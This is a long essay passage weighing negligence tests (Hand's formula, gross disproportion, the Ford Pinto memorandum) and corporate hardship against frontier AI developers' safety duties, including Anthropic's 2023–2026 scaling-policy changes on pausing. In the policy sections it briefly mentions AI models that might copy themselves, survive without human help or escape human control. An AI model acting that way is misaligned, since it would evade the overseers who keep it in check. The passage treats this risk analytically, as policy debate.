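Hand thought the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, because the wartime harbor was crowded and crews were constantly moving barges during the short January days. The owner therefore could not recover all of its loss.

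For a precaution that reduces a danger without removing it, *P* must be the *reduction* in the probability. The formula then compares the extra cost with the extra safety. Unlike Asquith's test, it is not weighted in favour of safety. If the props in the mine cost £1,000 and prevented £800 of harm, the owner could leave them out under Hand's formula.

Two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, Hand wrote that judges could hardly ever put numbers on these factors, except sometimes the cost of care. American judges usually just tell juries to ask what a reasonable person would have done.

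### One precaution under both tests

Suppose an accident would kill 1,000 people, and a $50 million safety measure would lower its probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The expected number of deaths would fall from 1 to 0.1. The measure would therefore prevent 0.9 deaths on average, at a cost of about $56 million per death prevented.

To apply Hand's formula, we need a price for those deaths. The US government uses the value of a statistical life, which it derives from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,370 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one death on average, which is the figure in the Department of Transportation's guidance for 2024. At that value, the benefit of the measure is 0.9 × $13.7 million, or about $12.3 million. This is less than the measure costs, so the developer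 may leave it out.

Under a gross disproportion test, we multiply the benefit by a disproportion factor before comparing it with the cost. British regulators have no official factor, but the Health and Safety Executive's guidance cites figures from the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for high ones.

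| Disproportion factor | Most the developer must spend | Must it take the $50 million measure? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Hand's formula) | $12.3 million | no |
| 2 | $24.7 million | no |
| 3 | $37.0 million | no |
| 4.06 | $50.0 million | just |
| 10 | $123.3 million | yes |

The verdict changes at a factor of slightly more than 4, so Asquith's test doesn't automatically require the measure. The value placed on a life matters as much as the factor. British officials have used about £2 million, or less than $3 million. At that value, the verdict would change only at a factor of around 20, and the developer could skip the measure even under the highest Sizewell factor. A test that sounds much more protective than Hand's can therefore require less spending if it places a lower value on a life.

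If the accident could kill all eight billion people alive, the factor hardly matters. At the American value, Hand's own formula would require a developer to spend $50 million on any measure that cut the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about one in 2.2 billion. Under either test, the developer's best defence would be to dispute the probability, which is also the number it is best placed to estimate and has the strongest reason to understate.

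### Efficiency and security

Richard Posner gave Hand's formula its best-known economic defense in *A Theory of Negligence* (1972). He argued that society is better off without a precaution that costs more than the accidents it would prevent. A company that has to pay for accidents only when *B* is less than *P* × *L* has a reason to take every precaution worth its cost, and no others. Someone who took Posner's view would think the $50 million wasted, since a hospital might save ten people with it at $5 million each. This is a fair point about public money, but it is less persuasive when the developer will give the $50 million to its shareholders.

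Gregory Keating, a legal philosopher who defends a rights-based account, objects to the comparison. In *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification* (2003), he argues that death and devastating injury are not comparable to slightly higher prices or lower profits. Death ends a person's chance to pursue any aims, while someone who pays a little more can still pursue nearly all of theirs. He therefore favors requiring precautions against significant risks of such harm up to the point of feasibility, where any more would threaten the activity's long-term survival. Waisman's rule for the bridge workers has a similar limit.

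Keating's standard already exists in parts of American law. In the cotton dust case of 1981, the Supreme Court held that the federal workplace safety agency had to protect textile workers from toxic dust as far as feasible, and did not have to show that the benefits exceeded the costs. But the agency can regulate only significant risks. In an earlier case about benzene, a plurality of the justices suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly insignificant, while a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant.

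In the $50 million example, if the same 1,000 people live near the plant, each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying without the measure. Keating would presumably require the measure unless it endangered the whole industry, and $50 million wouldn't endanger an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. But the same reasoning could require the industry to spend $5 billion, or about $5.6 billion per expected death prevented, and many people who reject Hand's formula would hesitate at that.

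Mark Geistfeld takes a position between these two. In *Reconciling Cost-Benefit Analysis with the Principle that Safety Matters More than Money* (2001), he argues that courts can respect this principle and still compare costs with benefits, as long as they give people's physical security more weight than the injurer's money. The appropriate amount of extra weight depends on the relationship between the parties. Buyers of a lawnmower face its dangers and also pay for its safety features through the price, so an ordinary cost-benefit test may give them what they would choose. A pedestrian endangered by a stranger's truck gets nothing in return for the risk.

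Geistfeld's distinction gives a reason for using a disproportion factor and explains why the factor might vary. It also suggests that frontier developers should face a fairly high one. Their customers are a bit like the buyers of the lawnmower, but a model that helped someone make a biological weapon would endanger people who had never used it. Posner could correctly reply that the extra weight has no obvious size, and the Sizewell factors do look more like rough judgments than derived results. But a factor of exactly 1 also needs a justification, and it is hard to justify to the pedestrian.

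### Cost in AI legislation

By late 2026 the European Union and California had laws in force for frontier developers, and New York had passed one. None of these laws contains a test like Hand's or Asquith's.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and they have no exception for measures that are too expensive. Cost may still matter indirectly, because the Act provides for a code of practice whose measures must be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks. A developer could argue that a very expensive response to a minor risk is disproportionate. The Act also sets duties, which do not yet apply, for "high-risk" uses such as software that screens job applicants. Developers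 must reduce the risks of these systems through design as far as is "technically feasible", which sounds closer to "physically possible" than to Asquith's "reasonably practicable".

The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers that sign it promise to define in advance which levels of systemic risk they will accept, and not to go ahead with a model unless its risks are acceptable. This resembles Lord Reid's test in *Bolton*, since a developer whose model is too dangerous can't reply that making it safer would be expensive. But the developers, rather than a court, decide how much risk is too much, and they may well consider the cost of precautions when they do.

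California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. The Act sets no minimum level of safety, so it needs no cost limit. A developer that considers a measure too expensive can leave it out of its framework. If the developer includes the measure and then skips it, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, however much the measure would have cost. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of catastrophe. Courts would probably have considered cost in deciding what was reasonable.

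SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenues above $500 million. In a way, this makes allowance for the limited means of people who create a danger, which the court in *Goldman* would not have done. However, it mostly spares small developers paperwork, and doesn't entitle them to release a dangerous model because they have little money.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Judges would have had to decide what made a risk unreasonable, and the cost of reducing it would have been an obvious consideration. Lawmakers later brought the Act closer to California's law and dropped the ban.

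Ordinary negligence law still applies alongside the American statutes. If a model injures someone in California, a court can ask whether the developer took reasonable care. The developer could argue that the precaution it left out cost more than the danger justified, as the owner of the *Anna C* might have argued about paying a bargee to stay aboard, but it couldn't argue that it was short of money.

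## The Ford Pinto: what counts as a cost to a company

A struggling farmer who has to pay for a firebreak he can't afford may lose his farm and his home. A company that has to pay for a safety measure also loses money, but it has no home to lose. Its loss can excuse it the way a person's loss sometimes does only if somebody is worse off, and it isn't obvious who that is.

The usual story of the Ford Pinto, the standard example of a company that put its own money ahead of other people's lives, is wrong about whose money was at stake.

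Ford began selling the Pinto, a cheap small car, in September 1970. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could crush it, and some Pintos leaked fuel and burned. In Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), the journalist Mark Dowie claimed that Ford had waited eight years to make some inexpensive improvements because an internal cost-benefit analysis had shown that making them sooner wasn't profitable.

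### The memorandum of 1973

The analysis was a memorandum by Ford's safety staff. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduces the central calculation, which compares the cost of reducing fuel leaks from vehicles with the value of preventing deaths, injuries and burned vehicles.

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
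| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Vehicles to modify** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

The modification cost only $11 per vehicle, but across all the vehicles the total was nearly three times the benefits. On the popular reading, Ford calculated that paying victims would cost less than fixing the Pinto, and so let people burn.

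Gary Schwartz, a law professor, disputed this reading in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). According to a summary in the trade publication WardsAuto, he found that the memorandum covered American vehicles in general, not the Pinto or Ford's vehicles in particular. It concerned fires after rollovers, whereas the Pinto was notorious for fires after rear-end collisions. Ford wrote it for federal regulators, who were considering a new safety standard, and didn't estimate what it would have to pay in lawsuits. Ford had been selling the Pinto for more than two years by the time it wrote the memorandum, so the memorandum can't explain the original design.

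The sources disagree about where the $200,000 came from. The economist Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, writes that Ford based it on what courts typically awarded for a death. WardsAuto, following Schwartz, says that Ford put a value on life because the regulators did. A breakdown of the figure in a teaching handout from AGSM, an Australian business school, seems to support Schwartz's account. It includes $900 for the funeral, $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering, and $1,000 for the employer's losses, which a court wouldn't normally award to the victim's family. The handout still ends with the popular story that Ford decided not to modify the Pinto based on this analysis.

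The figure of $200,000 per death was too low, wherever it came from. Viscusi cites a value of about $7 million for preventing a death in 2000 prices, or roughly $1.8 million in 1973 prices. At that value, the benefits would have been about $340 million, well over twice the cost. The modification was worth making at any value above about $690,000 per death. Even at $200,000, a disproportion factor of 3 would have required the modification, because it cost less than three times the benefits.

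### What Schwartz's corrections leave standing

Schwartz counted 27 deaths from fires after rear-end collisions in Pintos, far fewer than commonly believed. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), a business ethics article that draws on his work, reports that the car's overall death rate was 8.7% below the subcompact average in 1975 and 4.7% below it in 1976.

WardsAuto goes too far in concluding that nothing about the rear-end design made the Pinto particularly unsafe. A Ford analysis covering 1975 to 1980 put the Pinto's rate of deaths in rear-end fires about 22% above that of comparable cars. Schwartz warned against relying on this comparison, partly because it included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had its engine rather than its fuel tank at the back. But the Chevrolet Vega, a direct competitor, passed rear-end crash tests that the Pinto failed.

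Ford did sometimes count its own profits. In another case that Viscusi describes, a car going about 60 miles an hour hit a Ford Mustang II from behind, and Terri Stubblefield, a back-seat passenger, died in the resulting fire. The court quoted an internal Ford estimate that a program to make fuel systems safer would reduce the company's profits by $109 million between 1973 and 1976. Ford's staff had recommended putting off the safety measures until 1976, which would save $20.9 million. These calculations are much closer to what people think the Pinto memorandum was. The jury awarded $8 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter a defendant and are added to any compensation.

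The most famous Pinto lawsuit, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, arose from a 1972 crash in which another car hit a Pinto that had stopped on a freeway. The Pinto's driver died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. In 1978 a jury awarded him $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the trial judge thought the punitive award excessive and cut it to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld the reduction in 1981. The driver's family received $559,680, but a statute barred them from seeking punitive damages.

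Two weeks before the Grimshaw jury began its work, California's Supreme Court issued a decision that Schwartz believed encouraged manufacturers to weigh a design's risks against its benefits. Schwartz thought many companies hesitated to do this because juries still found it unconscionable.

### How jurors treat a company that did the sums

Viscusi tested this in two experiments, with 489 and 206 people eligible for jury service. Each person read one version of a story about a car with a dangerous electrical system. The manufacturer could have prevented ten deaths by spending $40 million, or $400 per car, on a better design, but had decided against it. Courts had already awarded $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since fixed the problem. After reading standard instructions, the mock jurors said whether they would add punitive damages, and how much.

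In every version below, the cost is $4 million per life saved. The versions differ in what the company had done before it made its decision.

| What the company did | Jurors favoring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, based on court awards | about the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the regulators' figure | no lower | $10 million |
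| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company didn't use | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, presented as one of a series that had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

A company that valued lives more highly therefore faced a larger penalty. Viscusi suspects that the $3 million served as an anchor, so jurors who wanted to show that the company hadn't cared enough had to name a bigger number. In *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi (2002) also reports that mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow instructions designed to produce economically efficient awards.

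He finds these results perverse. He thinks an analysis showing that a safety measure costs more than it is worth should protect the company from both punitive damages and a finding of negligence. Companies that expect juries to punish them for such analyses may stop doing them, and he suggests this may be why General Motors developed a culture in which staff avoided discussing safety at all. He found no sign that anyone at GM had ever compared the cost of replacing its faulty ignition switches, which became a scandal in 2014, with the danger they posed.

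The psychologist Robert MacCoun replied in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that nobody should be surprised, and pointed to the outrage over Ford's refusal to spend $11 on each Pinto. Schwartz had corrected this popular version of the story nine years earlier, but the mock jurors had probably heard it too.

But the jurors may also have objected to the company trading lives for its own profit, which is a better reason than disliking cost-benefit analysis. Most of them wanted to punish the company even when it had done no analysis, so they evidently objected to its decision. They were most lenient when they read that the extra cost *to consumers* would have been too great, and that the company had chosen other changes that might save more lives for less money. In that version, the company no longer seemed to be putting profit ahead of lives. The evidence for this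 explanation is thin, because that version changed several things at once. Only about a hundred people read it, so the drop from 85% to 76% could also be due to chance.

### Whose $137 million?

The corrected memorandum makes a similar appeal. The $137 million was the cost of modifying vehicles from every manufacturer, not just Ford, and buyers would probably have paid most of it through higher prices. Ford argued that a new rule would cost car buyers more than it would benefit people in burning cars. That was a bad argument because it put too low a dollar value on lives, but it depended on whether the rule would do more good than harm, not on how much Ford would suffer.

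The $109 million in the Mustang case was a cost to the agent, because Ford itself stood to lose the profits. If a company can have a demandingness limit, this kind of loss should count toward it.

### Can anything be a hardship for a company?

The philosopher Stephanie Collins argues in *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?* (2020) that companies can act and have duties, but can't object on their own behalf that a duty is too demanding.

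Collins argues that a duty can be hard on a company's members without being hard on the company. Her example is a small petrol station that two sisters own through a company, which employs three other people. If all five have to work nights without extra pay, their lives get worse while the company's profits rise. A company can also face hardship when its members don't. The station might lose its customers and close just as the sisters were about to retire and the three employees had found better jobs, so that the company would be gone but none of its members would have suffered.

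Closing ends a company's projects, and perhaps that is bad for the company itself. Williams appealed to a person's deepest projects when he defended George's refusal of the weapons job, but Collins argues that the reasons for protecting such projects don't carry over to a company. The petrol station may have sold petrol for forty years, but selling petrol matters to nobody except the people involved. The sisters could decide tomorrow to sell flowers instead, and the company wouldn't find this heartbreaking, though they might.

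The main defenses of a personal prerogative don't apply to companies, because they rely on things only people have. Scheffler's relies on how much people care about their own lives, but a company doesn't have a life to care about. Another relies on a person's ownership of her body. A company owns property, but losing property isn't comparable to losing part of one's body.

Some companies seem to have deeper commitments than a petrol station does. A newspaper may have defended its independence for a century, and a frontier developer's founders may have started it to make AI safe. Abandoning such a purpose would be a loss, but apparently to the readers who relied on the newspaper or the researchers who gave years of their lives to the developer, rather than to the company itself. Someone who thinks a group can have interests beyond those of its members would disagree, but would then have to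 explain why the group's interests should get extra weight against a stranger's life.

The sisters could more reasonably object that registering a company shouldn't take away each sister's permission to favor her own interests when somebody asks her for help. They still have that permission. If the neighbors ask one sister to sell her house to pay for a safer station, she can cite her own hardship. It doesn't follow that the company may use her permission to endanger the neighbors. The sisters also chose a form of business that usually protects their houses from the company's debts. Since they have gained from treating the company as separate from themselves, they are in a weak position to say that its losses are simply theirs.

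If Collins is right, a company can object to a costly duty only on the grounds that it is unable to do what the duty requires or that doing it would hurt other people too much. Its employees and shareholders count as other people because the company has the duty and they don't.

### A measure that would bankrupt the firm

Suppose the petrol station's old underground tank might leak into the neighbors' wells. A new tank costs $300,000, the company is worth $200,000, and no bank will lend it the difference. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so the company has no duty to buy the tank.

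But the company's duty was to stop exposing the neighbors to the danger, and it can still do that without buying a new tank, by emptying the old one and closing. Most safety duties have this form. A developer that can't afford to test a model properly, or doesn't know of any test that would show the model to be safe, can still decline to release it.

Inability is a better argument when stopping no longer removes the danger. If petrol has already reached the wells and the cleanup costs $1 million, the company has to pay what it can, but it can't have a duty to pay money it doesn't have and can't get from anyone else. The neighbors may still have a claim against an insurer, or against the sisters personally if they ignored warnings. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download is in a similar position because it can't recall the copies, although it could have waited before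 publishing.

Bankruptcy is also less final for a company than death is for a person. General Motors went bankrupt in 2009 and kept making cars. Even when a company disappears, its staff usually find other work, and its buildings and software are usually reused.

A petrol station that five people depend on for work may stay open despite a small risk from its old tank, because closing it would do more harm than good. In the invented units from the pond example, where a life is worth 60 and a job 3, closing the station would do the five people 15 units of harm. If the tank has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a neighbor, the expected harm is only 0.006 units, or 0.6 if we multiply it by 100 because the company would be causing the harm. The station would lose this justification for staying open if all five people had equally good jobs waiting for them. If the chance of a death were one in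 ten, the expected harm would be 6 units before any weighting, and a factor of 3 would be enough to close the station, however long the family had run it.

A rule like Waisman's, which does not require precautions that would destroy a whole activity, may be easier to defend on these grounds than a limit that protects each company. Drivers can go to another petrol station if one closes, but not if they all close.

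### Sorting a developer's losses

Suppose a frontier developer says that delaying a model for three months to test it would cost $2 billion. That figure could include different kinds of loss, which Collins's argument does not treat alike.

| Loss | Who bears it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Lost profit | The company, and through it the shareholders | Nothing on the company's own behalf; inability only if the company can neither pay nor stop |
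| Lost jobs | Employees | A third-party cost, which may be a serious hardship for each of them |
| Investors' losses | Shareholders and lenders | A third-party cost, usually spread across many people and limited to what they invested |
| Delayed benefits | Users, patients and others who would gain from the model | A third-party cost, which could be very large |

A developer that lists both lost profit and investors' losses may be counting the same money twice, because lost profit is already a loss to its shareholders. If customers spend $1.5 billion of the $2 billion with rival developers instead, the rivals' shareholders also gain part of what this developer's shareholders lose, and a pension fund that owns shares in all of them might lose little. Similarly, a job isn't lost overall if a rival hires the person the developer lets go.

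Losses to shareholders and employees still matter. A retired couple who put their savings into one company could be ruined, and an employee who moved her family across the world for a job could have to leave the country. But the developer can't give these losses the tenfold weight that Scheffler would let each person give to her own interests, because it has to be impartial between its investors and the people it endangers. It might even have to favor the people it endangers, who usually had less choice about being involved.

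### The lives that a delay would cost

A developer's best argument about third parties is that people would die waiting for its technology. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one in ten of these deaths, each three-month delay would mean 1.5 million more deaths, and the expense of even the largest testing program looks trivial by comparison. Aaronson's complaint about nuclear power, that excessive caution can also kill people, applies here.

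The argument is most persuasive if we count only people alive now, since nearly all of them will die of something that better medicine might have treated. If we also count future generations, a delay of a few months matters much less than even a small change in the chance that those generations will exist.

Even for people alive now, the delay has to be compared with what it prevents. If the three months of testing reduced the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about one in 5,300, they would save more than 1.5 million lives on average. The patients would be among the people saved. Someone who favors speed can answer that a few months of testing wouldn't reduce the danger that much. That may be true, and it would be a good argument against that test, but it needs evidence about the test. Some people who favor speed also say that development must come with adequate safety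 measures, which leaves open whether this test is one of them.

A developer also has to show that its own delay would keep patients waiting. If a rival will release an equally capable model next month, patients will wait a month at most. Developers often say that somebody else will build the technology anyway, but the more confident they are of this, the less they can claim that lives depend on their own schedule. Safety measures also don't always delay every benefit. A developer could hold back a general model that might help someone make a weapon and still let hospitals use a narrower system that reads scans.

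If Collins is right that lost profit has no weight of its own, the developer should also spend its own money before it asks anyone else to accept more danger. It could hire twice as many testers and finish in six weeks, or offer the medical system at cost while the tests continue. If it refuses because this would reduce its profits, it can't blame the safety measure for the part of the patients' wait that money could have avoided.

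The difference between helping and harming also matters. The patients need the developer's aid, but the people whom an unsafe model would injure have a claim that the developer not endanger them. A surgeon may not risk a healthy visitor's life to give five patients a slightly better chance. The comparison isn't exact, because advanced AI might both benefit and endanger almost everyone. But an 80-year-old with cancer has far more to gain from an early release than a healthy child, who would lose more in a catastrophe.

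Suppose, though, that the developer answers all these objections and shows that three months of testing really would lead to more deaths than it prevented. Testing for that long would then be *wrong*, rather than too much to ask of the developer. A passer-by who may keep her legs may also give them up, and we would admire her if she did, but the developer would be giving up other people's lives, which isn't admirable generosity. If the argument about patients succeeds, the developer has a duty to release the model, even if the release would make no money.

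## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026: burdens taken on by choice

In September 2023, Anthropic promised, roughly, to pause if its AI models turned out to be dangerous, and it withdrew that promise in February 2026. Ford never made a comparable promise about the Pinto's fuel tank. People who take on a burden by choice usually have less right to complain about its cost, so Anthropic needed a better reason for withdrawing than that pausing is expensive. It gave one, made up of several arguments, only one of which is about cost to the company.

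### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic (2023) made the promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models into safety levels based on those American laboratories use for dangerous germs. The company placed Claude 2, then its current model, at level 2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

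Each level required its own safety measures. At level 3, security had to be good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the model, and experts had to test it by trying hard to get dangerous help from it, without success. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay new releases whenever its models' capabilities grew faster than it could put the required measures in place.

Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it rejected the idea that it was acceptable for its models to be as dangerous as its rivals' already were, because that standard would lead to a race to the bottom. When Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for such policies in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it said that it was adopting its own policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most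 notable part.

The promise had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. The company could also revise the policy with its board's approval, though it expected most revisions to be small.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version, widened the exception. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, since its models would then add little to the danger. It would also acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and press the US government to regulate them.

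### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its level 3 protections, introduced in May 2025, and will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It will also publish a list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". The stricter measures for more dangerous models, such as security that could keep out a hostile state's hackers, are now mostly recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

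The company still promises to delay in two situations involving what it calls a "highly capable" model. In version 3.0 this meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The first situation is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make this kind of argument. It will then delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

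This leaves out the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are closely matched and nobody knows how careful the others are. Anthropic has made no promise to delay in that case. In *Edwards*, the mine owner had to prove that a precaution was not worth its cost, whereas here doubt about the competition counts in favor of going ahead.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, without restoring the promise to pause. In April it added that it might consider pausing in other situations too, which it described as mostly a clarification. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, strengthens this to say that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing". Anthropic also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults about the policy, the power to request external reviews of the risk reports and to approve the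 reviewers. Since July, a model has counted as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It did so in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy.

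| Policy | When rivals' conduct makes a difference | What the company undertakes to do in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and explain itself publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Admit the overall danger and press for regulation |
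| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Announce the change, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic has neither a clear lead nor strong evidence that its rivals are careful | Keep its level 3 protections and report on the danger |

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's 2024 clause both start from a high standard and allow the company to lower it if a rival is careless. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI writing in their own names, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that Anthropic's new policy does the reverse, starting from a lower standard and raising it only if rivals do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead. OpenAI's clause is stricter in this respect, but its requirement to stay more protective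 than a rival isn't very demanding if the rival has hardly any safeguards. The condition about overall risk constrains OpenAI more, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

### Three arguments about competition

Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. The danger from AI depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

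Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, put it more bluntly when he told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", in remarks that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He saw little sense in making commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", and denied that the company had made a U-turn.

This explanation could mean that stopping would cost Anthropic too much, that it would achieve nothing, or that it would make the world more dangerous. Only the first is an argument about cost, because the other two would be just as strong if someone offered to pay for the whole pause.

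Anthropic rarely argues in public that cost excuses it from safety duties. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that it had put the level 3 safeguards in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but that the costs might not stay reasonable at higher levels. Kaplan also worried that Anthropic would lose its relevance if it stopped. If Collins is right about companies, neither lost revenue nor lost relevance gives Anthropic a complaint of its own. Its relevance may matter to other people because of its safety research, but then the question is whether a pause would make them less safe.

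Anthropic also suggests in the announcement that some of the stricter safeguards may be impossible. It cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. But even if Anthropic can't put these safeguards in place, it could still stop, like the petrol station with its old tank.

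Developers sometimes say that competition forces them to continue. We do blame a bank robber less if someone was threatening him, but a company whose rivals are catching up risks only a loss of business. Compulsion is also normally an excuse that people offer after they have done wrong. A company that announces two years ahead when it will give in to pressure isn't being compelled, because it has plenty of time to change its plans.

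### If the danger will come anyway

Whether a pause would achieve anything depends on the kind of danger. If a terrorist could get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, withholding Claude would protect hardly anyone. But a model that might escape human control adds a danger of its own, however many other models might also escape.

Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by losing control of an AI system, and the chances are independent. The total risk is 9.6%. If one developer stops, it falls to 7.8%, so stopping removes almost all of that developer's 2%. Kaplan spoke of a scenario in which Anthropic would not be "contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem". That could be true of the risk that AI helps people make weapons, but it would rarely be true of the risk of losing control.

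Even when the argument is sound for each developer separately, all of them can use it at once. Barry didn't accept this excuse from the ten polluters, and he made an exception for Susan only if she *knew* that Sally would die anyway. A developer that merely expects its rivals to be reckless knows much less than that, and its rivals are also predicting what it will do.

Mowshowitz objects that the new policy lets Anthropic cross a danger threshold first. The 2024 exception applied only if another developer had already reached the threshold or nearly had. Under the new policy, if Anthropic believes a rival is two months behind, it can go ahead without the stricter safeguards and create the danger two months earlier than the rival would have. Its promise to delay when it is in the lead wouldn't prevent this, because the promise applies only when no competitor will have such a model soon.

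Anthropic's own rules require its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to a danger its rivals have already created. The company must also publish its reasoning. This seems better than letting its executives judge the claim alone, though they still supply most of the evidence.

### If less careful companies would lead

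The most serious argument against a pause is that it would put companies that are more reckless in the lead. This resembles the case for George taking the weapons job. If the argument succeeds, a pause is wrong, not just too much to ask.

The argument for continuing rather than pausing depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose that if Anthropic pauses, a less careful rival will build the first extremely powerful model, with a 10% chance of catastrophe. If Anthropic continues, it has a 40% chance of getting there first, with a model that carries only a 6% chance. The overall risk of continuing is then 8.4%, so Anthropic should continue. But with Anthropic still competing, every developer may hurry. If hurrying adds two percentage points to the danger of each model, the risk of continuing rises to 10.4%, and Anthropic should pause. Pausing becomes the safer choice once hurrying adds more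 than 1.6 points.

A company in this position will find it easy to believe the more convenient numbers. A developer's caution can also change. If Anthropic drops safeguards to keep up with its rivals, it gives up some of the extra caution that was supposed to justify keeping up. If its own model had a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 6%, continuing would reduce the overall risk by only 0.4 percentage points, even if nobody hurried.

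Someone who continues only because others won't stop has a duty to try to get everyone to stop. Williams and Freund think that, by Anthropic's own logic, it should be pushing harder for regulation, though they accept that the political climate makes this difficult. Anthropic complains that governments have moved slowly and put competitiveness ahead of safety.

In November 2025, Joseph Carlsmith, who questioned whether moral demands have to be manageable, explained why he was going to work at Anthropic. He held that no private company should be in a position to impose a risk like this on everyone, but that working at one could still be right. These views are compatible because one employee can't decide whether frontier developers exist, but she may reduce the danger by joining one. The company has much more control over the danger, so it can't justify itself in the same way. If its leaders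 agree that no company should have this power, they have a strong reason to support laws that would take it away.

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the work on version 3.0, thinks pausing alone could be right in some circumstances and has written a private list of them. But he doesn't trust anyone to describe those circumstances in advance well enough to commit to them, because they depend on the political climate and on what evidence of danger the company could show others. In early 2026 he expected that a pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and would encourage its competitors. He may be right about that, but nobody outside the company can check its conduct against a private list.

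### A fair share of caution

A developer whose rivals ignore their safety duties can also complain of unfairness. On Murphy's view, nobody has to do more because others do less. This gives Anthropic only limited support, because its fair share is what it would owe if every company complied, and it would have to pause in that case too.

A pause costs a developer more when others don't comply. Suppose a three-month pause would cost Anthropic $500 million if every developer paused, but $2 billion if it paused alone, because customers would switch to its rivals. Murphy's view might limit Anthropic's burden to $500 million, which would cover about three weeks of pausing alone. That burden is still substantial, and it isn't unfair to anyone.

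Anthropic's promise to be as careful as its competitors resembles a fair-share principle, except that it sets the company's share by what rivals do rather than by what they ought to do. If they all did very little, Anthropic could keep its promise by doing very little too. Mowshowitz objects that "reality does not grade on a curve", and the people in danger could make the same objection.

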